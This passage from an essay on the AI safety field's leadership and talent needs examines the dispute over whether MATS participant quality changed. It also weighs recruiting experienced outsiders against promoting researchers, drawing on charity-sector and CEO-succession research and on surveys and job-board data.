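Habryka's argument about imitation seems stronger than his argument about organised enemies. The 2022 complaints about feigned interest in effective altruism suggest that imitation is a real problem, but examples of organised enemies are harder to find. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, Habryka writes that a community's most intense enemies tend to be former members who invested a great deal before someone asked them to leave. His examples come mostly from quarrels among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He recommends turning poor fits away early, but several readers doubted that anyone could identify them that soon. One guessed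 that a member who posts nothing obviously bad is at least 20 times as likely to be a good fit as a poor one.

This advice is also hard to reconcile with making leaders prove themselves first. Someone might spend three years writing and working in junior posts before learning that nobody will back them. They could find that out much sooner through a short programme.

### Did MATS participants get worse?

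The two men then argued about MATS itself. Kidd wrote that it had raised its bar with every programme for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought it obvious that the typical participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He granted that they might be better machine-learning researchers, but said they contributed less to the field than the early participants had.

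Kidd answered that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who finished the application. He also reported steady rises in mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a coding test. He rejected the claim about half the participants, but agreed that the average participant now spent far more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, which he thought was good. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups, but they attracted little interest.

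Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate is just what adverse selection would produce. Suppose that 100 people apply to a programme, 20 of them are good, and the selection process passes 80 per cent of the good applicants and 10 per cent of the others. The programme accepts all 24 people who pass, of whom 16 are good. Once the programme is famous, 1,000 people apply. Forty are good, but the others have learned what selectors look for, and 20 per cent of them now pass. Now 224 people pass, of whom 32 are good. If the programme still has 24 places and fills them at random from those who passed, it will get three or four good participants, while its acceptance rate will have fallen from 24 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Better selection or better applicants could easily reverse this result, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of participants' quality. Part of the fall at MATS came from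 a larger applicant pool, which grew from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

Mentors' ratings are more informative. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) compares the four cohorts that ran between summer 2024 and early 2026.

| Cohort | Participants rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
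|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Seventh | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Eighth | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Ninth | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote, the ninth cohort had not yet begun, and quality showed no steady rise or decline across the previous three. MATS concluded that quality had been remarkably stable, and pointed out that keeping it stable while the cohorts grew was something of an achievement. But the comparison starts with the sixth cohort, so it leaves out the early cohorts that Habryka praised.

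Kidd's other measures add little support to his argument. MATS (2026) found in three successive cohorts that CodeSignal scores helped predict who was admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, since MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, but it still makes rising scores poor evidence of rising quality.

The ratings also cannot show whether participants understand AI risk less well than they used to. Mentors score each person on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these scores. A mentor who likes someone's experiments will tend to give that person a higher score for AI safety knowledge too.

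A commenter on Kidd's essay who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts wrote that most people in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought much about it. The commenter recalled more deeply impressive people in the fourth, but also more very incompetent ones, and guessed that quality had fallen slightly. Another reader suggested an innocent explanation, that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and MATS had since run out of them.

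MATS does give some weight to understanding. It asked applicants for the summer 2026 programme to rank the risks from AI, and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to the reference, and 3.8 per cent of the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. Habryka was not alone in worrying about this. The same analysis mentions a memo by Chris Ackerman that called for stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety.

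Better data could settle the dispute. Assessors whom both men trust could read undated applications and final reports from early and late cohorts. MATS could ask each new cohort to explain, without help from AI, why advanced AI might be dangerous, and keep the answers for comparison. It could also publish each long-serving mentor's ratings over the years, which would remove the effect of new mentors with different tastes. For leadership, the best few participants matter more than the average. If the fourth cohort really had more people at both extremes, MATS could have kept its average steady while producing fewer potential leaders.

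The MATS data also support Habryka's conclusion in another, clearer way. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything MATS could measure in an application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in later ratings for three successive cohorts. These figures are rough because each sample had fewer than 70 people. The analysis suggests that selectors may be able to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but that they are largely guessing when they rank the strongest applicants. If selectors can learn so little from an application about who will do well in a few months of research, they can probably learn even less about who could run an organisation for five years. Watching people work is a better test, and a fellowship is one way to do that. However, MATS found in 2023 that two months was sometimes too short to recognise promising researchers, and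 offered a four-month extension partly for that reason.

### The older worry about dilution

Habryka's complaint about MATS is part of an argument that had been going on for several years. Kidd traces the argument to an influential 2022 memo, which opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Funders were similarly cautious about letting young organisations grow quickly. Kidd accepts that holding an organisation back is sometimes right, but thinks that doing so habitually discourages ambitious founders, who cannot rely on support if they succeed. He notes that AI companies kept growing two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Habryka replied that this had been bad for the world. Kidd agreed, but said it was also bad if the number of people working on safety failed to keep up.

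In May 2023 Kidd answered the critics in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. They had said that rapid recruitment produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, led some of them to work on making AI more powerful, and filled the field with people who were naive or deferred too much to others. MATS, he wrote, recruited mostly through AI safety channels, paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to know the basic arguments. Participants also had to write a plan explaining which danger their research addressed. He estimated that adding one typical participant to safety research would offset adding five to ten typical researchers to capabilities work, so the programme would do good even if a few people in each cohort ended up working on capabilities.

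Those safeguards concern the participants, but *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the worry that many of the people leading university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023 were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. Because they aimed to get people into the field, they had less reason to check whether their arguments were sound.

Kidd wrote in 2025 that he did not really understand the concern about dilution. A reader replied with the example of Eternal September. Users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, gave that name to the period from 1993 when newcomers began arriving all year round, too quickly for the regulars to teach them the customs. If AI safety grows 1.25-fold a year, as Kidd reports, and nobody leaves, a fifth of the people in the field have been there for less than a year. If it grew a hundredfold in eight years, that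 share would rise to 44 per cent, and about two-thirds would have less than two years' experience. Leaders trained quickly in such a field would have few experienced colleagues to correct them.

Kidd's 2023 memo used dilution to argue *for* founders. Kidd thought that an organisation loses its sense of purpose when it outgrows its managers, and that the field should therefore grow by adding small, focused organisations. That would protect each organisation's sense of purpose, but require many more people who can set a direction.

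A related debate is about public campaigning. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Neither position settles who should lead, since even a mass movement can accept members who know little about AI and still choose its leaders carefully.

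### How a badly chosen leader does harm

Leaders multiply mistakes as well as good work. A commenter on Kidd's essay helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was to persuade a participant with little interest in AI safety to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's systems more capable. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but warns that the people easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused.

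The earlier formula for a founder's contribution, *n*(*v* − *u*) − *r*, allows for this. Suppose eight staff would otherwise have done work worth 0.5 each, and a founder with poor judgement leads them into slightly harmful work, worth −0.25 each. If the founder's own research is again worth 1, the founder's contribution is 8 × (−0.75) − 1 = −7. The successful founder in the earlier example added 3, so it would take more than two successes to make up for one such failure.

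Bergal, who makes the strongest case for field-building, accepts that it can do real damage by misrepresenting important ideas to large audiences, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving power to individuals who make the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms. Her best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the bad, and she expects most future efforts to go well if "thoughtful, high-context individuals" run them. By adding that condition, she concedes a good deal to Habryka, who wants founders to demonstrate context and good judgement first.

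### Good managers who do not write

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a MATS mentor, reached a similar conclusion to Habryka's using a different test. In a comment on Kidd's essay, he wrote that founders constantly have to decide what is best with no mentor to defer to, and often don't find out when they were wrong. He therefore recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, and struggles to think of one that went well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Even Hobbhahn, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, wrote that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organisation and learn there.

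Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it. He said that Nanda himself had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most valuable mentors. Kidd agrees that strong researchers should found research organisations. He thinks advocacy, field-building and product companies may not need founders with research skills, although he acknowledges that the best field-building founders had usually done some field-building before.

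MATS is a difficult case for anyone who wants leaders to have a long record first. Stanford students started it alongside their studies, and Kidd joined its organisers after taking part as a trainee and sending them a document on how to improve it. Shlegeris told Bergal that events had discredited any rule of thumb that would have advised against working on MATS in its early days. Still, Kidd had some record before he took charge. He had worked under a mentor who published, and his document had let the organisers judge his ideas about the programme.

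That kind of evidence suits many leadership jobs better than public essays do. An essay can show that someone understands AI risk, but reveals little about whether they can hire well, dismiss someone fairly or keep to a budget. If funders relied on essays, they would pass over able managers who write only for colleagues, and might back fluent writers who are unfit to manage. The problem is worst for heads of operations, who seldom have a reason to publish theories about AI. Habryka's alternative, a long period with a good mentor, would identify some of these people, provided the mentor watches them make decisions and is willing to say when they make bad ones.

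Founders can also divide the work. Nanda doesn't object to people with little AI safety expertise founding something with a partner who has plenty, and Kidd likes to pair a strong operator with a strong researcher. This would let a capable manager start sooner, with a partner who can tell whether the work is worth doing. But each new organisation would still need at least one experienced person, so the number of experienced people willing to leave their current work would limit how many organisations could start.

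## The case for recruiting experienced people

Some people in AI safety think the field is trying to train leaders it could hire instead. Learning to manage staff, run a budget or get a proposal through a government department takes years, and plenty of people in other lines of work already have these skills. They argue that it would be quicker to teach an experienced manager about AI risk than to teach management to a 24-year-old who understands AI risk.

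Experienced people could come from outside the field or from within it. Senior managers, policy specialists and organisers from outside know how to run things but may know little about AI. Researchers already in the field know the arguments and the people, and some of them could give up research to lead.

### Committed juniors and experienced outsiders

Employers would like both experience and commitment, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that for senior operations roles they mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The evidence for this is anecdotal. Suppose a 30-person institute must choose its head of operations from two candidates, a 25-year-old who spent two years running a university AI safety group and a 45-year-old who has managed operations at a museum. The younger candidate may sign a bad lease or spend a year putting off a dismissal. The older one will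 probably avoid both mistakes, but might save money by cutting the visitors' programme through which the institute finds its best researchers.

How much familiarity with AI safety matters depends on the post and the size of the organisation. An accountant can do good work without a view on AI risk, because an AI safety charity's accounts follow much the same rules as any other charity's. A programme manager needs such a view to decide which applicants to admit and which mentors to trust. According to Zurek, almost every operations post in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while a large organisation has many posts that do not.

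Field-building requires even more context. Someone who trains newcomers has to predict what skills the field will need, and someone who advises donors has to know which organisations do good work. Zurek doubts that people can bring this knowledge from another field or get it from a reading group. Zurek had organised an effective altruism community before moving to AI safety, and still needed a six-month fellowship with a mentor in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka's demand for strategic judgement also applies to posts that set an organisation's direction.

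### What employers and career changers report

Two experienced managers who were trying to enter AI safety themselves published a pair of interview studies in 2026. For the first, on employers, they approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews (two with the same person) and one written reply, mostly from senior staff in field-building and governance. They sorted the transcripts by theme, using AI for a first pass and checking its work by hand. They had originally hoped to create a fellowship for generalists, which gave them a reason to find a shortage, and they warned that their findings were only indicative because they had done so few interviews.

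These employers reported a shortage of people with years of experience in operations, management or policy, not of motivated juniors. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs within weeks. One organisation hired someone with no background in the field to deal with outside institutions. The recruit learned the essentials within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The participant who had done the most hiring preferred people from other non-profits, who were used to compliance rules and funding cycles.

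A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand thought nobody could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. The employers disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager with no research background would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more.

Employers rarely get what they want by hiring experienced outsiders and waiting a month or two, so a few weeks may not be enough. The interviewers' later work with career changers suggests some reasons. They spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety or had done so, and to seven more organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move into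 AI safety the most complicated career change they had attempted. Most had come forward after reading the earlier study, so the sample probably over-represents frustrated applicants. The interviewers also did not separate those who had succeeded from those who were still trying.

The hiring process put off some experienced candidates. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates knew the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. Someone who cares a great deal about AI risk but has never been to an effective altruism conference could easily fail such questions. A reader with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several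 people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, and replied that public health workers constantly have to act with too little information.

Most interviewees had also spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences while trying to enter the field, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Seven had come to feel they could not keep going. Five had started their own projects instead.

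Employers had problems too. One received 670 applications for a single post. Another said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready for the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with the zero to five qualified applicants that Kairos and Constellation reported. But looking promising in an application is a lower bar than being qualified. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

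The interviews are decent evidence that experienced people are applying and that clumsy hiring loses some of them, but weak evidence of how well those people would have done, because we can't infer from one successful recruit how often such hires fail. A reader who had worked in regulated finance said that his industry accepts some bad hires as normal and sees an empty post as the greater risk. A bank can tolerate a bad hire more easily than a charity with four employees, where that person is a quarter of the staff.

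### Organisers from other movements

Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. One reader found this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every US state and some four million members. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements also have decades of experience, and the reader estimated that tens of thousands of people work in organising roles across them. The reader added that if people in AI safety are happy with the people they already have, they should say so rather than claim that the others don't exist.

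Zurek had conceded in an earlier reply that such people exist, but said they are hard to find. They have no common professional community, and their job titles seldom include "field-building". This is inconvenient, but recruiters deal with it all the time. An employer could start by contacting the people who run training for trade unions or student chapters for environmental groups.

It is less clear whether these organisers would be good at the work. Mass movements mostly try to recruit as many people as possible and keep them active, whereas much of AI safety field-building is choosing a few people and getting them into suitable jobs. An organiser who has built 50 local chapters could help university groups a lot, but would be much less help in choosing mentors for MATS. An organisation could test this cheaply by hiring two or three such people on six-month contracts to work alongside someone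 who knows the field.

### A grantmaker's objection

Grantmakers working on AI policy often have little policy experience. Zurek asked one of them, whom the review does not name, why. The grantmaker answered that senior people in AI safety are usually doing something too valuable to leave, and that experienced people from outside the field do not always work out. The grantmaker added that sharing a funder's aims and showing initiative have little to do with age, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn.

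The grantmaker also thought that employers overrate experience in political advocacy, because campaigners rarely find out which of their efforts worked and often disagree about it. This is a fair point about judging whether a policy makes AI safer, but if feedback is that poor, a young grantmaker won't learn much from it either. A former legislative aide also knows things that don't depend on such feedback, such as who drafts a bill and when it is too late to change one. Zurek notes that the grantmaker had started in the job early, and so was defending a path that had worked for them.

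People disagree about how much experience grantmaking requires. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming an excellent generalist in a field before making grants in it. But Hazell says that Coefficient gave him his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and his former colleague Jake Mendel has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical strategy. Hiring junior people has limits, though. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, so at least six of the ten were new to the team. New graduates also need experienced managers, as Muehlhauser said of Coefficient.

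The objection seems stronger for grantmakers than for executives. A 25-year-old grantmaker usually has a manager who can question a decision before the money goes out, while an executive director of the same age has only a board, which may meet four times a year.

### Moving researchers into leadership

Bergal proposes that recent hires at large research organisations should found or help to lead field-building ones. She includes recruits at policy and government bodies, such as the RAND think tank and Britain's AI Security Institute. Her proposal seems at first to be the opposite of the grantmaker's advice.

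The two positions are compatible, because Bergal is talking about marginal hires, the people whose employers would miss them least. Losing its newest recruit slows a laboratory of 40 researchers a little, but losing someone who supervises six others may stall a whole team. In the formula for a founder's contribution, *r*, the value of the founder's own research, would be small for the recruit and large for the supervisor.

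However, a recent recruit may have no more management experience than someone who has just finished a fellowship, though they do have context. Bergal thinks that running programmes and events mostly takes enterprise, social skill and competence in operations. A laboratory hiring someone to run experiments has little reason to test for these, so it is not surprising that Shlegeris could not say how many of the people Bergal had in mind could run programmes and events.

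Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that people do too little field-building, but thinks researchers should do more of it alongside their research. Part-time field-building would be one way for researchers to learn about their own abilities without leaving their jobs. They could, for example, organise a weekend retreat for 30 students.

Bergal made a similar move. She joined Coefficient in 2021 and split her time between technical grants and field-building grants. She later gave up the technical half because she thought the field-building team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks the technical opportunities look much better now, which weakens the comparison. She was also comparing two kinds of grantmaking, so her estimate is only weak evidence about what a particular researcher should do.

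Researchers also stay where they are because they fear being unable to return. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that Coefficient insure the people it wants as field-builders by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years if they try, fail and cannot find another decent job. A full claim would cost between $120,000 and $300,000. The reader expected most people to find work within months, which would make the guarantee fairly cheap.

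Zurek is less enthusiastic about turning researchers into leaders, because excellent researchers are unlikely to also be excellent managers. Zurek suspects that researchers sometimes step in out of duty when an organisation cannot replace a departing leader. One employer in the interview studies had seen researchers do this and then learn to manage people from outside courses and AI tools. Another employer had researchers running operations, and colleagues had to correct their work.

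Hiring experienced leaders from outside also increases the number of experienced people in the field, which moving researchers into leadership does not. Senior researchers who can supervise others are already scarce, and one who becomes an executive may leave several fellows without a mentor.

### The leadership deficit in American charities

American charities had a very similar debate 20 years ago. In 2006 Bridgespan, which advises non-profits, predicted that charities would soon run short of leaders. *The Leadership Deficit*, by Bridgespan's Thomas Tierney in Stanford Social Innovation Review, estimated that charities with annual revenue above $250,000, excluding hospitals and universities, would need 640,000 new senior managers between 2007 and 2016. That was 2.4 times as many as they then employed.

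Departures accounted for 55 per cent of the predicted need, growth in the number of charities for 42 per cent, and larger management teams for the rest. The calculation assumed that the number of charities would keep growing as it had between 1995 and 2004, and that retirements would rise for a few years as the baby boomers aged. The predicted need ranged from 330,000 under more cautious assumptions to 1.25 million under bolder ones. Tierney urged charities to pay more, develop their own staff and recruit beyond their usual acquaintances, from among business managers, civil servants, retiring military officers and people returning to work after raising children.

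Accounts of what happened next seem to conflict. Bridgespan's 2009 survey, commissioned by American Express, put senior vacancies in 2008 at 77,000, 43 per cent above the forecast, according to NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Seek to Fill 24,000 Leadership Roles in Downturn*. But Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) wrote that the predicted exodus of leaders had not come either before or after the recession. It suggested that many older leaders had stayed to steady their organisations, or because the recession had upset their retirement plans.

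Bridgespan's follow-up study, *The Nonprofit Leadership Development Deficit* (Kramer and Landles-Cobb, 2015), drew on a survey of 438 senior executives. It found that demand had grown about as much as Bridgespan had predicted, but that supply had grown with it, and charities had mostly found the leaders they needed. Retirement was a minor cause of the vacancies. Only 6 per cent of senior leaders had retired in the previous two years, while 12 per cent had left for another organisation and employers had asked a further 7 per cent to go. Charities were creating many of the vacancies themselves by hiring one another's managers. The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Face Internal Leadership Shortfall* reports that 44 per cent of senior posts went to people from other organisations.

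Charities filled most senior posts from outside. Kramer and Landles-Cobb found that internal candidates filled only 30 per cent of these posts, about half the rate in business. Bridgespan (2010) gives a similar figure of 25 per cent for the 18 months to December 2008, and Associations Now's *The Case for Grooming Internal Talent* (2017) cites a later survey in which about a third of non-profit executives were internal hires.

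Kramer and Landles-Cobb think this is a mistake. They cite business research in which outside recruits took twice as long as internal ones to become productive, and as many as 40 per cent of executives hired from outside failed within 18 months. Half of their respondents blamed departures partly on a lack of opportunities to develop, although 57 per cent mentioned low pay. They mostly recommend giving staff more challenging work, with support from a mentor. At Good Shepherd Services, a New York charity, the finance director coached a quiet member of her team, Yan Li, and let her practise running budget meetings. Li ran all of them during the director's maternity leave and was promoted when the director came back.

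Bridgespan sells leadership training and in 2006 ran a service that matched managers with charities, so it stood to gain from both diagnoses. Its experience still suggests some caution about predicted shortages. A forecast that extrapolates from a period of rapid growth may correctly predict the number of vacancies but be wrong about whether anyone will fill them. Charities, however, could hire from one another on a large scale, and most of their managers did not need to understand a subject as unfamiliar as AI risk.

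Finding none to five qualified candidates for a generalist post in AI safety is not so unusual by charity standards. Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that searches for senior charity executives often produced only one to three, compared with four to six for similar jobs in business. If 640,000 managers were 2.4 times the existing number, those charities employed about 267,000 senior managers in 2006. One in a thousand of them, or 267 people, might be enough to transform a field with perhaps two or three thousand workers. Many people have management experience, but AI safety has trouble finding those who also want to work on AI risk and can persuade an employer that they understand it.

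### Chief executives from inside and outside

Business researchers have spent decades comparing chief executives hired from outside with those promoted from within. Most of this research covers large companies, whose profits are much easier to measure than progress in AI safety.

*CEO selection as risk-taking* (Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,027 changes of chief executive at American public companies between 2006 and 2011. It counted new chiefs as outsiders if they had joined the company less than two years before taking over, and 43 per cent had. It then measured the change in each company's return on assets, relative to its industry's median, from the two years before the appointment to the four years after it. A company that went from three points below the median to two points above it would score plus five.

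Scores for both groups clustered around zero, but the outsiders' scores were more spread out. 25 per cent of outsiders left performance within two points of where they found it, compared with 45 per cent of insiders. Since struggling companies are more likely to hire outsiders, the researchers also compared similar companies.

| Comparison | Appointments | Insiders with a change above 6 points | Outsiders with a change above 6 points |
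|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 1,027 | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| Same industry, year and earlier performance | 266 | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| Similar likelihood of hiring an outsider | 652 | 27.6% | 35.6% |

The changes in the table include both gains and losses. The gap is smaller in the fairer comparisons but does not disappear. Quigley and colleagues attribute it to limited knowledge on both sides. A board has watched its own managers for years but knows an outside candidate mainly by reputation, and the outsider knows little about the company. A board that guesses right may get someone better than anyone it already had. Quigley and colleagues also cite a small earlier study in which chief executives from a different industry had more extreme results than those from a rival company.

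Other research is less favourable to outsiders. *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions and found that insiders improved long-term performance, while outsiders changed strategy more and the changes led to worse results. A Yale study of five years of appointments at the largest American companies also found that insiders did better, especially in the first year (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025, *Yale study shows CEOs picked from within drive higher returns*). Its lead researcher said it was "not even close", but the raw comparison is unfair because companies in trouble are more likely to look outside. By contrast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is an Outsider CEO a Good Choice?* found no average difference within three years, and an advantage for outsiders in some circumstances.

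There is much less research on charities. *Leadership succession and the performance of nonprofit organizations* examined 15 successions at Chinese environmental groups and found four combinations of conditions that led to good results. The conditions involved the founder's continuing control, the board, the group's professionalism, the political climate and the new leader's strategy. Fifteen cases are too few to show whether charities should promote insiders or recruit outsiders.

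The business evidence slightly favours insiders, and more strongly supports the view that outsiders are risky. But an insider in these studies is usually a seasoned executive, often a former chief operating officer, so the evidence doesn't support promoting young people because they already work in AI safety. A researcher who left Apollo to run BlueDot would count as an outsider, however well they knew the field. The studies instead support preparing an experienced deputy to take over, but most AI safety organisations are too small to have one.

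A gamble also does less harm when someone can stop it early. A funder that supports ten organisations may reasonably take chances on outsiders if it would notice a poor leader within a year. In AI safety, the funder may not notice, for the reasons Habryka gives.

### Borrowing experience and choosing a route

Organisations can get some of the benefit of experience by recruiting an adviser or board member instead of a new leader. In *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background*, a former school principal describes coaching the director of an AI safety organisation every week. Researchers comparing American non-profits' tax filings from 2010 to 2021 estimated that fundraising revenue rose by about 12 per cent on average after a business executive joined the board. Some executives may have chosen charities that were already doing well, and money is only part of what an AI safety organisation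 needs. Still, a good adviser costs little and can help a young director with a dismissal or a budget without having to decide what research to fund.

An organisation that needs a full-time leader has to decide which of a candidate's weaknesses other staff can make up for. An executive from outside the field could work beside a strong research director, and a researcher in charge could hire an experienced head of operations.

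| | Experienced person from outside | Researcher from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hiring may take months. Learning the field takes weeks by some employers' account, and much longer for strategic posts. | Can start quickly, but may need years to become a good manager. |
| Cost | A senior salary, plus search costs of up to half a year's pay. | The research and supervision they give up, which is small for a recent recruit and large for a senior mentor. |
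| Context | Usually little at first. This matters least in finance and law. | Usually strong. |
| Management skill | Tested, but in a different setting. | Often untested. |
| Main way of failing | Runs the organisation efficiently in the wrong direction. | Chooses a sensible direction but runs the organisation badly. |

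## How far a lack of people limits donor-funded organisations

The arguments for training leaders and for recruiting them both assume that AI safety organisations have too few. Weronika Zurek looked for evidence of this in spring 2026 and found very little. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* infers from the scarcity of experienced people in most other roles that leaders are probably scarce too, and mentions a few organisations that had struggled for a long time to hire one. But Zurek found no systematic data on leaders and no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Zurek also knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising applicants. Zurek guesses that people start somewhere in the low tens of AI safety organisations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few achieve much.

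Even a severe shortage of leaders would be hard to see. If a researcher reluctantly takes over from a departing director, the post looks filled, and if nobody founds an organisation, there is no vacancy to count. The lack of data is therefore a poor reason to think that leaders are plentiful. There is more evidence about research supervisors and grantmakers, and some people treat it as evidence about chief executives too.

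### Surveys of people who already lead

Zurek cites only one survey result on leadership, and it comes from effective altruism as a whole. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or advise the movement's central organisations. When asked which skills would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years, they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7 on average. If all 25 answered, at least 19 gave it the top mark. Philosophical training came last with 3.0, and many technical skills scored lower than management.

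The question covered every cause the movement supports, including global health and farm animals, and the respondents thought that only about 27 per cent of its resources should go to AI. The organisers had chosen that year's guests partly for their role in decisions about branding and funding. The question also mixed importance with scarcity, although a charity can value a good accountant very highly and still find one within a month.

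Rethink Priorities then asked respondents to imagine a typical hiring round and name the payment that would make up for getting their second-choice candidate instead of their first, or for leaving the post empty. Respondents also estimated the monetary value of a similar person joining the movement. The table gives the mean answers.

| What respondents valued | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
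| First-choice candidate instead of the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First-choice candidate instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A person of similar potential joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

These means are much higher than a typical respondent's answer. Suppose five directors value filling a post at $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $10 million. The mean is $2.17 million, but the median is only $200,000. In the real survey, the highest answers were typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest, so one or two answers could account for most of the mean. For example, respondents valued hiring a second-choice junior candidate over leaving the post empty at $189,667 on average, but the median was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be roughly what a hire costs. Going by the median, it may often not be worth hiring the second choice.

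Rethink Priorities preferred means because it wanted to estimate what all the hires were worth together. That is reasonable for a donor deciding how much to spend on recruitment across a movement, provided the highest answers are right, but they may not be. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some complained that these questions were too hard. The wording did not specify how long the recruit would stay or whether to subtract the salary, so $1.45 million is difficult to compare with the cost of a senior employee. Many respondents also worked on building the movement, so placing a high value on new members helped justify their own budgets.

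If an employer had only one suitable candidate, losing that person would be almost as bad as leaving the post empty. The respondents valued their first-choice senior candidate at $1.45 million more than nobody but only $455,278 more than their second choice, so on average they expected the second choice to provide about two-thirds of the value. The proportion was almost the same for junior posts. These averages are weak evidence because they come from only 25 people, who found the questions confusing, but they do not suggest that a typical senior vacancy attracts only one good candidate.

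The respondents also did not think they had enough money. Rethink Priorities asked how large a one-year grant each organisation could use before extra spending became half as cost-effective. The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million and a mean of $7.84 million, which implies that 11 organisations answered.

An older survey, from 2023, focused on AI safety. Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent questions to 54 experts and received 19 replies. They warned that the results were the opinions of experts whom the Centre's experienced staff happened to know. The respondents most wanted the field to reach more information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Some also asked for senior researchers and people who could get things done. Replies about what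 was going badly included "too much funding", although Marius Hobbhahn called the field underfunded that same year. The survey is now mainly useful for showing that a few dozen well-informed people can disagree a lot about what is scarce, and that their views can date quickly.

Benjamin Todd and a colleague at 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 heads of AI safety organisations in 2025. According to the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Survey results*, employers found it hardest to recruit excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Chief of staff is the closest of these to a leadership role, because the job involves helping a director run an organisation. But the newsletter doesn't give the number of heads who mentioned each group, so it is unclear how widespread the shortage of chiefs of staff is. It was also written to encourage job-hunters.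 Several heads thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship gave talented people enough context for most posts outside technical research, and that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for a policy job.

All of these surveys are likely to understate a shortage of chief executives, because they asked people who already lead organisations, or who advise them, what kind of staff they would like. Sitting chief executives are unlikely to report such a shortage, because their own organisations have already filled the post. Board members who have just run a search, and funders who wanted to start something but could not find anyone to run it, would be best placed to report it.

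### What job advertisements can measure

Zurek also analysed 3,654 vacancies in AI safety and security that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each vacancy with the main skills it requires. Zurek picked out 349 leadership posts by searching their titles for words such as "chief", "head", "director" and "founder", and compared the tags.

| Main skill required | All 3,654 vacancies | 349 leadership vacancies |
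|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6.0% |
| Management | 14.0% | 52.4% |

Many vacancies have more than one tag, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent. The operations figures are also somewhat too high, because the board included strategy under operations until mid-2024.

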